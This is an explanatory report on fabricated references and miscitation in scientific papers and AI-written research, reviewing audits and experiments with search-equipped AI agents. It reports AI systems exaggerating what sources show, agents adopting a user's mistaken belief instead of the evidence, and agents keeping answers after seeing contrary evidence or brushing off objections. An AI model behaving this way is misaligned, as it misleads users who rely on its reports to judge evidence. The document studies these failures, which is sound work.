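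Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, 57% more than the 10.6 in other papers. This is worrying when judging a hypothesis, because readers rely on reviews for a summary of the evidence, and Greenberg's study showed how far a few reviews can spread a claim.

The team estimated that 91% of the references its system flagged as fabricated really were. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, noted that this validation used 500 records and that the letter gave few details of the AI-assisted steps. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, objected that Topaz and colleagues did not separate references on which a paper's conclusions depend from those cited in passing. This gap is serious for hypothesis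 laundering because an invented trial cited as the main evidence does far more harm than an invented paper cited for background.

When the team checked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers, so readers would almost never have found a correction. Many of the papers were recent, and publishers may not have known about the references before the audit.

### Why the two biomedical estimates are so far apart

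Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years of biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in August 2025 alone. Both teams used PubMed Central, and both counted cited works whose titles they could not find.

The comparison is fairer when both results are expressed as hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% comes to at most 1,400. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 at the end of 2025. Even after allowing for the references that Zhao and colleagues excluded, their figure is more than twenty times that of Topaz and colleagues.

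The most likely explanation is that Topaz and colleagues checked only references that carried a PubMed number. These made up 97.1 million of 125.6 million references, so 23% went unchecked. A reader explained the problem in a comment under the Retraction Watch article. Few journals ask authors for PubMed numbers, so in most cases the publisher or PubMed Central probably adds them by matching each reference to a known article. An invented article would receive a number only if the matching software mistook it for a real article. Most invented references would therefore have no number, and the audit would have excluded them.

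At the end of 2025, about 0.013% of the references that Topaz and colleagues checked were fabricated. The rate among all references would reach 0.27% if about 1.1% of the unchecked ones were fabricated. That is quite plausible, because the unchecked group would contain nearly all the references that match nothing. Neither team appears to have tested this by checking a sample of the 28.5 million unchecked references.

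Accounts of the letter differ on which references the team checked. Practical Neurology reports that the team excluded references without a PubMed number, but Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, write that a DOI was also enough. If a DOI was enough, the restriction would explain less of the gap, because the audit could have caught invented references whose DOIs lead to real but unrelated articles. Such references were common in Linardon and colleagues' test.

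The filters may account for some of the remaining difference. Topaz and colleagues measured how many of their positive results were correct, but not how many fabricated references they missed. Strict filters usually make positive results more reliable but miss more fabricated references. A nonexistent work with a Google Scholar entry might also have passed as real.

The check by Zhao and colleagues' students makes a large overestimate unlikely. If the excess in PubMed Central were twenty times too high, nearly all of the 100 unmatched references the students looked up should have been real works, and the regression would have failed the comparison. The figure of 4,046 is therefore best treated as a minimum. It is still useful because it counts specific references in identified papers, which a publisher can look up and correct. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is a better guide to the size of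 the problem but doesn't identify individual papers.

### Smaller audits with checks by hand

Other teams have examined fewer papers and confirmed each fabricated reference themselves, which shows how often automatic checks raise false alarms. Sakai and colleagues searched for titles cited in 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). Their software flagged 2,950 papers, but the researchers judged a reference nonexistent in only 295 of those. About 5% of papers with a single flagged reference contained a nonexistent one, compared with all of the papers with nine or more flagged references.

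Xu and colleagues audited 2.2 million citations from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Sixteen people spent about a month checking 2,530 flagged citations and confirmed that 739 of them, in 604 papers, were invalid.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) is the clearest warning about errors in these audits, because it corrects İlter's own earlier result. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of research on language models could not be traced to a source. After a reader asked about the numbers, İlter repeated the audit using the surveys' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs. The extraction had joined DOIs to the words that followed them, treated fragments of tables as references, and found no citations in 16 of the papers. None of the 939 citations that İlter had called phantoms corresponded to a fabricated reference.

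The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%, and 11 of them were in two papers. İlter had an AI assistant draft the verdicts, and no second person checked them independently. Zhao and colleagues also took some references from PDFs, but a steady level of extraction errors would cancel out because it would be part of their baseline.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) started with 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021. They looked up 464 suspicious ones by hand and confirmed that 30, in 14 papers, were hallucinated. Most of the suspicious references were real, and some looked wrong only because a database had garbled a reference that was correct in the printed paper. All 30 hallucinated references appeared in 2025 or 2026. At the field's main American conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

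Of these 30 references, 17 combined the title of a real paper with invented authors. Zhao and colleagues' title search would have accepted all 17 as genuine. The sample is too small to say how common such hybrids are elsewhere, but it suggests that title matching can miss a large share of the references corrupted by language models. A hybrid reference does less damage to the evidence than a wholly invented one, because the reader can still find and open a real paper.

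GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. It found fabricated citations in 53 of them, according to *HALLMARK* (2026). *Hallucination Detector* (2026) puts the total at 100 fabricated citations, each of which three to five expert reviewers had missed.

The broadest of the smaller audits was a joint project by *Nature* and Grounded AI, described by Naddaf and Quill. Grounded AI took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, divided equally among five large publishers, and ranked them by how suspicious their references looked. *Nature*'s journalists then checked the top 100 by hand. They found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 had genuine references, and 13 remained unclear.

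If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held for all of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. The rate is a minimum for this sample, because nobody checked the other 3,900 or so publications by hand, although the software rated a few hundred of them as being at some risk. Applying the rate to all publishers is more of a guess, since smaller publishers have fewer resources for checking references.

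| Literature | Share of papers with at least one fabricated or untraceable reference |
|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 0.3% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 2.6% |
| Eight AI and security conferences, 2020–2024 | 0.9% |
| The same eight conferences, 2025 | 1.6% |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | 1.1% |
| Main American computing education conference, 2026 | 2.3% |
| Five large publishers, all subjects, 2025 | 1.6% |
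| Biomedical papers in the *Lancet* audit, 2025 | 0.2% |

The hand-checked audits of work from 2025 and 2026 used different methods, but most found fabricated references in between 1% and 3% of papers. All of them probably undercount. Sakai and colleagues, for instance, looked only at references that mentioned an ACL conference or arXiv. Small differences between the rows mean little, because the teams set different standards for calling a reference fabricated.

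Xu and colleagues' data on the eight AI and security conferences begin before ChatGPT. An average of 0.9% of papers had an invalid citation in 2020–2024, more than half the rate in 2025. Authors already had chatbots in 2023 and 2024, but untraceable references also have older causes, such as careless copying. An audit that attributes every untraceable reference to AI will therefore overstate AI's role.

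### Did language models cause the rise?

The unmatched rate was stable until late 2022 and then rose in all four of Zhao and colleagues' collections, which points to language models as the cause. But the steepest increase began only in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to the 100 to 200 days that a journal takes to publish a submission. That is too short to explain 18 months, and it cannot explain why the rate followed much the same course on arXiv, where authors post papers without waiting for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors began to use AI search and research assistants around mid-2024, but neither team tested its explanation.

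Stronger evidence is that hallucinated references are more common where AI writing is more common. Zhao and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on a sample of arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more signs of AI writing had higher rates of hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers. A second detection method gave a similar result. Such detectors make mistakes. Careless authors might also both use AI more and copy references badly, but carelessness alone would not explain why the rate of hallucinated references rose when it did.

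CIDRAP reports that Topaz and colleagues name two other possible contributors. One is the growth of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality papers. The team found 11 papers from 2025 in a single surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. Each of these papers had only one or two fabricated references, like most of the others, so paper mills could account for part of a rise that is spread thinly over many papers. Paper mills can also use language models, in which case AI is still the source of the references, but fewer of them come from honest authors who forgot to check.

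The other possibility is that the databases changed which journals they include. If PubMed Central had added many poor journals, its rate could have risen without any change in how authors work. Zhao and colleagues removed preprints from their PubMed Central sample because the archive had recently begun to include them. A change at PubMed Central could not have raised the rate on arXiv or SSRN. If the catalogues that the team used to look up titles had begun to miss more new papers, real references would have gone unmatched, which could have affected all four collections. This is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because the proportion of works that the students searched for and found to be nonexistent was about what the regression predicted.

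Language models are therefore very probably the main cause of the increase, although paper mills may have written an unknown share of the affected papers. But Sakai and colleagues argue that a single nonexistent reference in a paper does not prove that the paper's author used AI, because the author may have copied the reference from Google Scholar or imported it through reference-management software.

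Authors sometimes confirm that a false reference came from a language model. After Cabanac, the Toulouse researcher, reported the false reference to his work, a co-author of the paper told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested it and that it had been included by accident during drafting. The co-author also said the team had used ChatGPT to help find references and had independently verified them all. The journal corrected the reference in March 2026.

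## Tests of whether real sources support the claims attached to them

A reference can point to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes an AI agent that was asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. The agent reported an efficacy of about 91% and cited a PubMed number that belongs to an ophthalmology study, which never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the agent named the correct trial in its text, but a reader who followed the reference would have found nothing to confirm the figure.

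Software can look up a title in seconds, but to detect a miscitation, somebody has to read the source, find the relevant passage and decide how much of the claim it supports.

### Grading the support

A source can support a claim to varying degrees. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026), which describes software built for a competition on this problem, distinguishes four categories: direct support, partial overstatement, a source that is only on the same topic, and an irrelevant source. Other schemes add a category for contradiction.

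Take an imaginary pilot study of 24 surgical patients at one hospital. Those in green rooms went home half a day earlier on average, and the researchers wrote that green rooms may shorten stays, although the difference could be due to chance. Four writers cite it with a perfectly correct reference:

| Sentence citing the study | Grade |
|---|---|
| In a pilot study of 24 patients, those in green rooms left slightly earlier, possibly by chance. | Full support |
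| Green rooms shorten hospital stays after surgery. | Partial support |
| Green rooms reduce wound infections. | No support |
| Patients in green rooms stayed in hospital longer. | Contradiction |

The second sentence is the hardest to judge. The study is on the right subject and its result is in the direction the sentence claims, but the writer has left out the small sample, the single hospital and the researchers' doubts, and has presented one past result as a general rule. A lenient judge would accept the sentence and count two errors among the four, while a strict judge would count three. Much of the variation between published error rates probably comes from decisions like this.

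A source may fully support a claim and still be inadequate for what the reader intends to do. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats adequacy as a separate question. The first sentence describes the pilot study accurately, but a study of 24 patients would be weak grounds for repainting a hospital.

### How often human authors miscite

Medical researchers have been checking citations by hand since the 1980s. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 citations with their sources. The citations date from 1984 to 2022, before chatbots were common, so they provide a baseline.

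Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% of the citations were wrong. In 8.0% of all citations the error was major, meaning that the source did not support the claim or the author seriously misrepresented the source. One author stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that did not mention the condition. Another 7.8% had minor errors, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also counted it as an error to cite a review for a result that came from another paper. In the case Greenberg studied, this habit helped a few reviews spread the β amyloid claim.

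The error rate did not improve over four decades. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), gave higher rates, 25.4% for all errors and 11.9% for major ones, but it counted citations differently. Authors often cite the same reference more than once, and some studies reported only the number of references, so the 2025 analysis assumed an average of 1.56 citations per reference for those studies. With the same adjustment, the 28 studies from the earlier analysis give a rate of 17.0% for all errors, almost exactly the 2025 figure.

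Individual studies differ so much that a new one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. In a 2020 study by Baethge, 21% of the incorrect citations were highly important to the paper's message and 74% were of intermediate importance.

### Medical answers and deep research reports

SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) automated this kind of check for medical answers written by language models. According to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), the cited sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on which of the seven models wrote them, and about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported.

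The failure rate is much higher for responses than for statements because one unsupported statement makes a whole response fail. If each statement had a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others, a response with five statements would pass only 17% of the time. The rate for statements is therefore fairer to compare with human citation errors. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an even worse result from earlier research on systems that search the web, in which only 51.5% of cited statements were fully supported.

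In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) checked claims in reports by deep research agents against the wider scientific literature rather than the cited source alone, because that source may be outdated, disputed or selected to fit. Specialists with doctoral-level training proposed questions in their own fields and judged individual sentences in the AI-written reports on those questions. A sentence counted as unsupported if any part of it was contradicted or remained uncertain.

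The resulting collection has 944 claims from 20 reports. Huang and colleagues set aside 621 of these, from 15 reports in five fields, for testing. They had planted errors in 120 of the 621, and 27.0% of the rest were unsupported. This figure can include sentences that match their source but conflict with the rest of the literature, so it is not a miscitation rate. It also overstates the error rate for a typical sentence if the sampling worked as intended, because the team chose claims that were important or likely to be wrong. But these are the claims a reader's opinion of a hypothesis would usually depend on.

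### Summaries that go further than the paper

Many researchers now read an AI summary before the paper, or instead of it. If the summary exaggerates the result, they may cite the paper for a claim it doesn't make. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested for such exaggeration in 4,900 summaries. Ten models wrote them from abstracts and articles in leading science and medical journals.

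One of the abstracts reported that two specific weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index, and described the drug as safe, although the quoted conclusion was only about blood sugar.

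Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of general conclusion: statements about a whole category of people or things, results stated in the present tense, and recommendations. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one. When the models were simply asked to summarize the abstracts, 89 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 46 of DeepSeek's. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (40) were also higher than for the abstracts, but the increases were not statistically significant.

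Asking for accuracy often made the results worse. When models were told not to introduce inaccuracies, DeepSeek's number rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the instruction may have backfired the way telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, but they did not test this.

They also compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were about as cautious as the articles. The odds of a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'.

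These figures measure changes in wording, some of them harmless. Replacing "reduced" with "reduces" counts as a broader conclusion even if the evidence would justify it, and it counts the same as recommending an untested treatment. The percentages therefore aren't rates of serious error, but they do show that the models usually changed the wording towards a stronger claim.

A model can also alter a claim after a human author has cited the source correctly. Al Kalbani and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which AI tools changed the meaning of a text when asked only to correct its grammar. If that happens in a cited sentence, the citation remains, but the source may no longer support the claim.

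### Results for models released in 2026

The largest count of miscitations by newer models comes from Jeong, who gave three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.1) biomedical search tools and asked them unanswered scientific questions. Of the 4,863 references they gave, only 0.7% did not exist. An AI judge compared the title and abstract of each real reference with the claim it was cited for. It found full support for 37.4%, partial support for 46.7% and no support for 15.9%. A second AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, found no support for 10.6%.

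| Model | Real references | No support, first judge | No support, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |

The first judge, GLM-5.1, was rating its own references, which makes its low ratings more believable, although it rated only 97. Jeong also checked the references in the benchmark's model answers, which a language model had drafted. Nearly all of the PubMed numbers were real, but about 74% of the papers did not support the claims attached to them.

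Better access to the papers does not remove the problem. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) and Google's NotebookLM all 102 articles from a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Each tool had to record how every article used the term and supply a quotation. All the quotations from Codex and Claude Code were word for word, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101.

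The tools were much worse at judging what the articles contained. All three recognised the 18 articles that discussed the plume in depth. But they also classified many of the 84 that mentioned it only in passing as substantial discussions: 40% for Claude Code, 77% for NotebookLM and 79% for Codex. A writer who relied on these classifications would think several times as many papers had studied the subject as really had. An exact quotation would make this error harder to notice, because the quoted words do appear in the article.

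The same tools each wrote a synthesis of the 102 articles. Two expert reviewers, who did not know which tool had written which, found the syntheses largely accurate, but all three exaggerated how far the literature agreed. One claimed "absolute consensus", although the tools had been instructed to describe something as a consensus only if the sources demonstrated it. One synthesis also repeated a mistake found in several of the articles, describing the plume as moist when it is dry by the original definition. A citation check against any of those articles would not have caught the mistake, because they all contain it.

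In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) measured this kind of exaggeration in seven systems. They call a conclusion smoothed if the cited documents partly support it but it is stronger or broader than they justify. Their software extracts a report's main conclusions and has two AI agents search everything the report cites, one for support and the other for limits and contrary results. An AI judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The results below come from the largest of the four sets of questions.

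| System | Conclusions | Material smoothing (3 or more) | Severe smoothing (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 430 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 443 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 445 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 404 | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 435 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 408 | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 434 | 93.4% | 35.3% |

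An agent told to find limitations will probably find some for almost any conclusion, so the differences between systems are more informative than the percentages themselves. Gemini cited two to five times as many documents as the GPT-5.6 systems, which gave the agent checking for limitations more to search. But for any one system, reports that cited more documents did not score noticeably worse, so this probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Singha Roy and colleagues think agents smooth partly because they don't read their sources, and found that Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Yet Luna was one of the two best systems, so the amount of reading cannot explain the whole ranking.

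The evidence supports a large fall in fabrication by systems that search, which now seldom invent references, but it shows no clear fall in miscitation. None of these tests gave the same task to the 2026 models and their predecessors. Jeong's 15.9% is about half the 30% that SourceCheckup found for GPT-4o, but if partial support also counts as a failure, Jeong's figure rises to 62.6%, about twice GPT-4o's. Peters and Chin-Yee compared older and newer models on one task and found that the newer ones tended to generalise more, but the newest models they tested date from early 2025.

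### How far the judges can be trusted

Human raters agree fairly well about whether citations in journal articles support the claims attached to them. Baethge and Jergas found an average kappa of 0.73 across the seven studies that reported it. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement may be better for major errors than for minor ones.

Deep research reports are harder to judge. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among those they gave to specialists. The specialists classified only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, even though they were working in their own fields and part of their pay depended on accuracy. About four in five of these claims contained a planted error, so most of the mistakes were probably false claims that the specialists accepted. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three further rounds in which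 they reviewed verdicts and reasons from increasingly capable AI agents. Across the claims, they replaced their own wrong verdict with a correct AI verdict 22.4% of the time and were misled by a wrong one 2.8% of the time. An expert's unaided first reading is therefore a weak standard for evaluating an AI judge.

Jeong's two AI judges agreed with each other more than with people. Their kappa on whether a paper supported a claim was 0.755. In a preliminary check by people without medical expertise, agreement with the AI verdicts was only 0.29 in one comparison and 0.51 in another, and the people found fewer miscitations. The people may have missed errors that a specialist would see, or the AI judges may be too strict. Jeong has not yet had medical experts settle the question, so the 10.6% and 15.9% figures are provisional. Two AI judges can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't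 show that they are right.

Jeong's AI judges read only the title and abstract of each cited paper, so they might have missed support that appears only in the body, or accepted a claim that the abstract states confidently but the discussion qualifies. When Jeong repeated the check with the full text of 149 cited papers, 16.1% gave no support, slightly more than with abstracts alone. At least in this small sample, reading only abstracts did not inflate the error rate.

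The model that writes the claim may also see only the abstract if it cannot access the full paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) compared how strongly a model rated a paper's main result after reading different parts of the paper. In some fields, the model rated the result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion, where authors usually explain their doubts. The study covers one model and a few journals from a single publisher. If the pattern is general, a model that sees only the abstract will tend to overstate what the paper found, and a judge that reads the same abstract will tend to approve the overstated claim.

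### Comparing AI with human authors

The closest available comparison is between major citation errors in medical journals and references in Jeong's test that did not support their claims. Human authors made major errors in about 8% of citations, and 11% to 16% of the three AI models' combined references gave no support. DeepSeek-V4's rate, 8% to 13%, was close to the human average. A new study of human authors could be expected to find major errors in 2% to 26% of citations, and all of these rates except GLM-5.1's are well within that range.

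The comparison is rough for several reasons. Jeong's questions have no settled answer, so the models may have had few papers that directly supported what they wrote, whereas many citations in journal articles are for established facts. The journal articles had also gone through revision and peer review before anyone counted their errors, while the AI answers came straight from the model. These differences probably make the models look worse than they would on the same task. But the AI judges rated nearly half of the references as partial support, and human raters might have counted some of those as errors.

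The evidence against AI is stronger for overgeneralisation, because Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI and expert summaries of the same articles. The models overgeneralised far more than the experts did. But those experts write for doctors who would notice exaggeration, and press officers or authors promoting their own work might do no better than the models. The models tested are also at least a year and a half old.

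AI systems therefore probably miscite somewhat more often than human authors if nobody checks their work, but the gap is much smaller than for fabricated references, which were rare before language models. A direct comparison would have the same judges grade human and AI citations on the same questions without knowing which were which, and no one appears to have done this with the 2026 models. Even that comparison would cover only the sources a writer chose to cite.

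## Experiments on one-sided evidence search

Even careful citation checking will not reveal that a search found mainly studies on one side of a question. Several teams have therefore run experiments in which they know every document an AI agent could have found, so they can compare what it read with what it missed.

### What five favourable studies are worth

Imagine that 20 independent and equally good studies have tested the hypothesis that green wards shorten hospital stays. Eight had favourable results and twelve had unfavourable ones. Suppose a study has a 2/3 chance of a favourable result if the hypothesis is true and a 1/3 chance if it is false. Each favourable result then doubles the odds that the hypothesis is true, and each unfavourable result halves them. A reader who starts with even odds and sees all 20 studies should end up at 16 to 1 against the hypothesis.

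Now suppose an AI agent returns five studies, all favourable. If it drew them at random, five doublings give odds of 32 to 1 in favour. But if the agent looks for favourable studies and returns five whenever five exist, the reader learns only that at least five of the 20 were favourable. That is almost certain if the hypothesis is true (99.997%). It is also likely if the hypothesis is false. The chance of four or fewer favourable results is then

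Σ C(20, k) · (1/3)ᵏ · (2/3)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4, which is 15.2%

so the chance of at least five is 84.8%. The five studies are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true.

| What the reader sees | Calculation | Odds for the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 studies | 2⁸ × (1/2)¹² | 1 to 16 |
| Five favourable studies drawn at random | 2⁵ | 32 to 1 |
| Five favourable studies, returned whenever five exist | 0.99997 ÷ 0.848 | about 1.2 to 1 |

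A reader who mistakes the selected studies for a random sample overstates the evidence by a factor of about 27. In a literature of 100 such studies, at least five favourable ones would almost certainly exist whether or not the hypothesis were true, so finding them would not support it.

True statements can mislead when someone selects which ones to report. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) describes a salesman who may make only true statements about a box that might contain a diamond, but can leave things out. Davis's *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019) uses a coin that favours either heads or tails, landing on that side two thirds of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the reporter chose those three flips before seeing them, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the reporter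 mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

The reader can work this out only if they know there were ten flips. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) analyses the same problem for an expert who may hide unfavourable experiments. If the audience knows the maximum number of experiments the expert could have run, the expert can prove that nothing is missing by disclosing that many results. Readers of an AI-written report usually don't know this maximum.

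Real studies also differ in quality and may share data, as two of the β amyloid papers in Greenberg's study probably did. Each study should therefore rarely count as a full doubling.

### Planting a wrong hypothesis before the search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether a user's mistaken belief leads an agent to search one-sidedly. They generated 1,000 small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that no model could know the answers from its training. Each of the 200 collections used for this test has three documents that support the correct answer to a question, such as who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, and three that support a wrong one. The correct documents are first-hand records from the time, and the wrong ones were written later.

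The agent has a keyword search that returns up to three documents with short excerpts, and a tool that opens one document in full. It can use these tools up to eight times before answering. In one condition, it receives only the question. In another, the user also names a person they believe is the answer, says they aren't sure, and asks the agent to check. The belief is wrong, and the user gives no evidence for it.

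Xiao and Yu tested ten models but excluded Claude Fable 5 from this comparison because it often returned empty answers, and did so more often in one condition than in the other. The table shows the results for the other nine. Counter-evidence means a document that supports the correct answer. Each pair of percentages compares trials without the user's belief to trials with it.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Found counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Gave the wrong answer after opening it |
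|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |
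| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

The same mistaken belief caused different failures in different models. The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. When Sol opened a document with the correct answer, it never gave the planted one. Qwen3-Next usually had the counter-evidence in its search results but did not open it. GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 found and opened it about as often as before, but in some trials they still gave the planted answer. MiniMax opened it a little less often, but it too failed mainly after opening it.

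The search queries explain much of what happened to the GPT-5.6 models. The share containing the planted name rose from 14% to 79% for Luna and from 15% to 68% for Sol, and a keyword search for the wrong author returns documents about that author. Xiao and Yu cannot tell whether the models preferred to confirm the user's belief or merely reused a name from the question, but either habit would cause problems in a literature search.

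It is also unclear whether the effect is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. The models may instead have trusted the user or tried to please them. Suggesting the correct answer raised accuracy, by as much as 30.5 points for Luna. But when Xiao and Yu asked each model to state its own first guess before searching, accuracy changed detectably for only one of the nine models. This fits the idea that a hypothesis harms accuracy more when it comes from the user, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models' own guesses differed in content from the planted ones and were sometimes right.

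### Reading the counter-evidence and keeping the answer

Agents also disregard evidence in more realistic research tasks. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave agents questions about biological data, then gave them the same questions after removing or reversing the evidence for the expected answer. Harmless changes, such as shuffling the order of the cells and genes, altered the agents' answers no more often than rerunning the agents on the same data did. When the evidence was removed, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They noticed the loss and often gave the original answer anyway.

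Reversing the evidence also often failed to change the answer. In most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict with well-established biology, which could have been a reasonable ground for distrusting the data. The models most likely remembered the expected answer from their training. Xiao and Yu designed their fictional worlds to prevent this, but it could happen in a literature review on a familiar subject.

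*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) examined more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas, mostly of chemistry and materials science. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step of an agent's reasoning as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief. In 68% of the runs analysed, the agent obtained a result and continued without using it. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. The exact rates are uncertain because one of the tested models also did the labelling, and they may not apply to newer models, since all three are at least a year old.

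*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report in which an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro concluded that a hypothesis was refuted because no method exceeded 85% accuracy on test data the agent had generated. An earlier version of those data had produced 100% accuracy. In the discussion section, the agent called it plausible that its data were harder than real data, but dismissed this possibility for reasons that didn't address it. Readers who see that the agent considered this objection might trust the report more.

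### Telling agents to look for counter-evidence

An obvious remedy is to ask for contrary evidence. Xiao and Yu tested two extra instructions on six of the models, in trials where the user still suggested the wrong answer. They told the agent either to search explicitly for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering, or to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen.

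| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong suggestion | Change when told to seek contrary evidence | Change when told to read both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling the agent to seek contrary evidence helped four of the five models that needed help, and Sol recovered nearly all the accuracy it had lost. But MiniMax became less accurate, even though it opened counter-evidence 7 points more often. It already gave the wrong answer in nearly half of the trials in which it had opened a correct document, so more reading did not help. GLM-5 opened counter-evidence barely more often than before, yet its accuracy rose by 30 points, apparently because it made better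 use of what it read.

The instruction to read both sides helped less than the other instruction for every model that had lost accuracy, probably because it applies only to answers the agent has already seen. An agent whose queries all contain the wrong name may never find the right one, yet it can follow the instruction without searching further. A user who asks for "both sides" of a medical question could have the same problem if the first search returned only one side.

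These tests were exploratory and don't support a rule about which instruction suits which model. They do show that counting contrary sources is a poor way to judge a report, because an agent can open a contrary source and still answer as if it hadn't.

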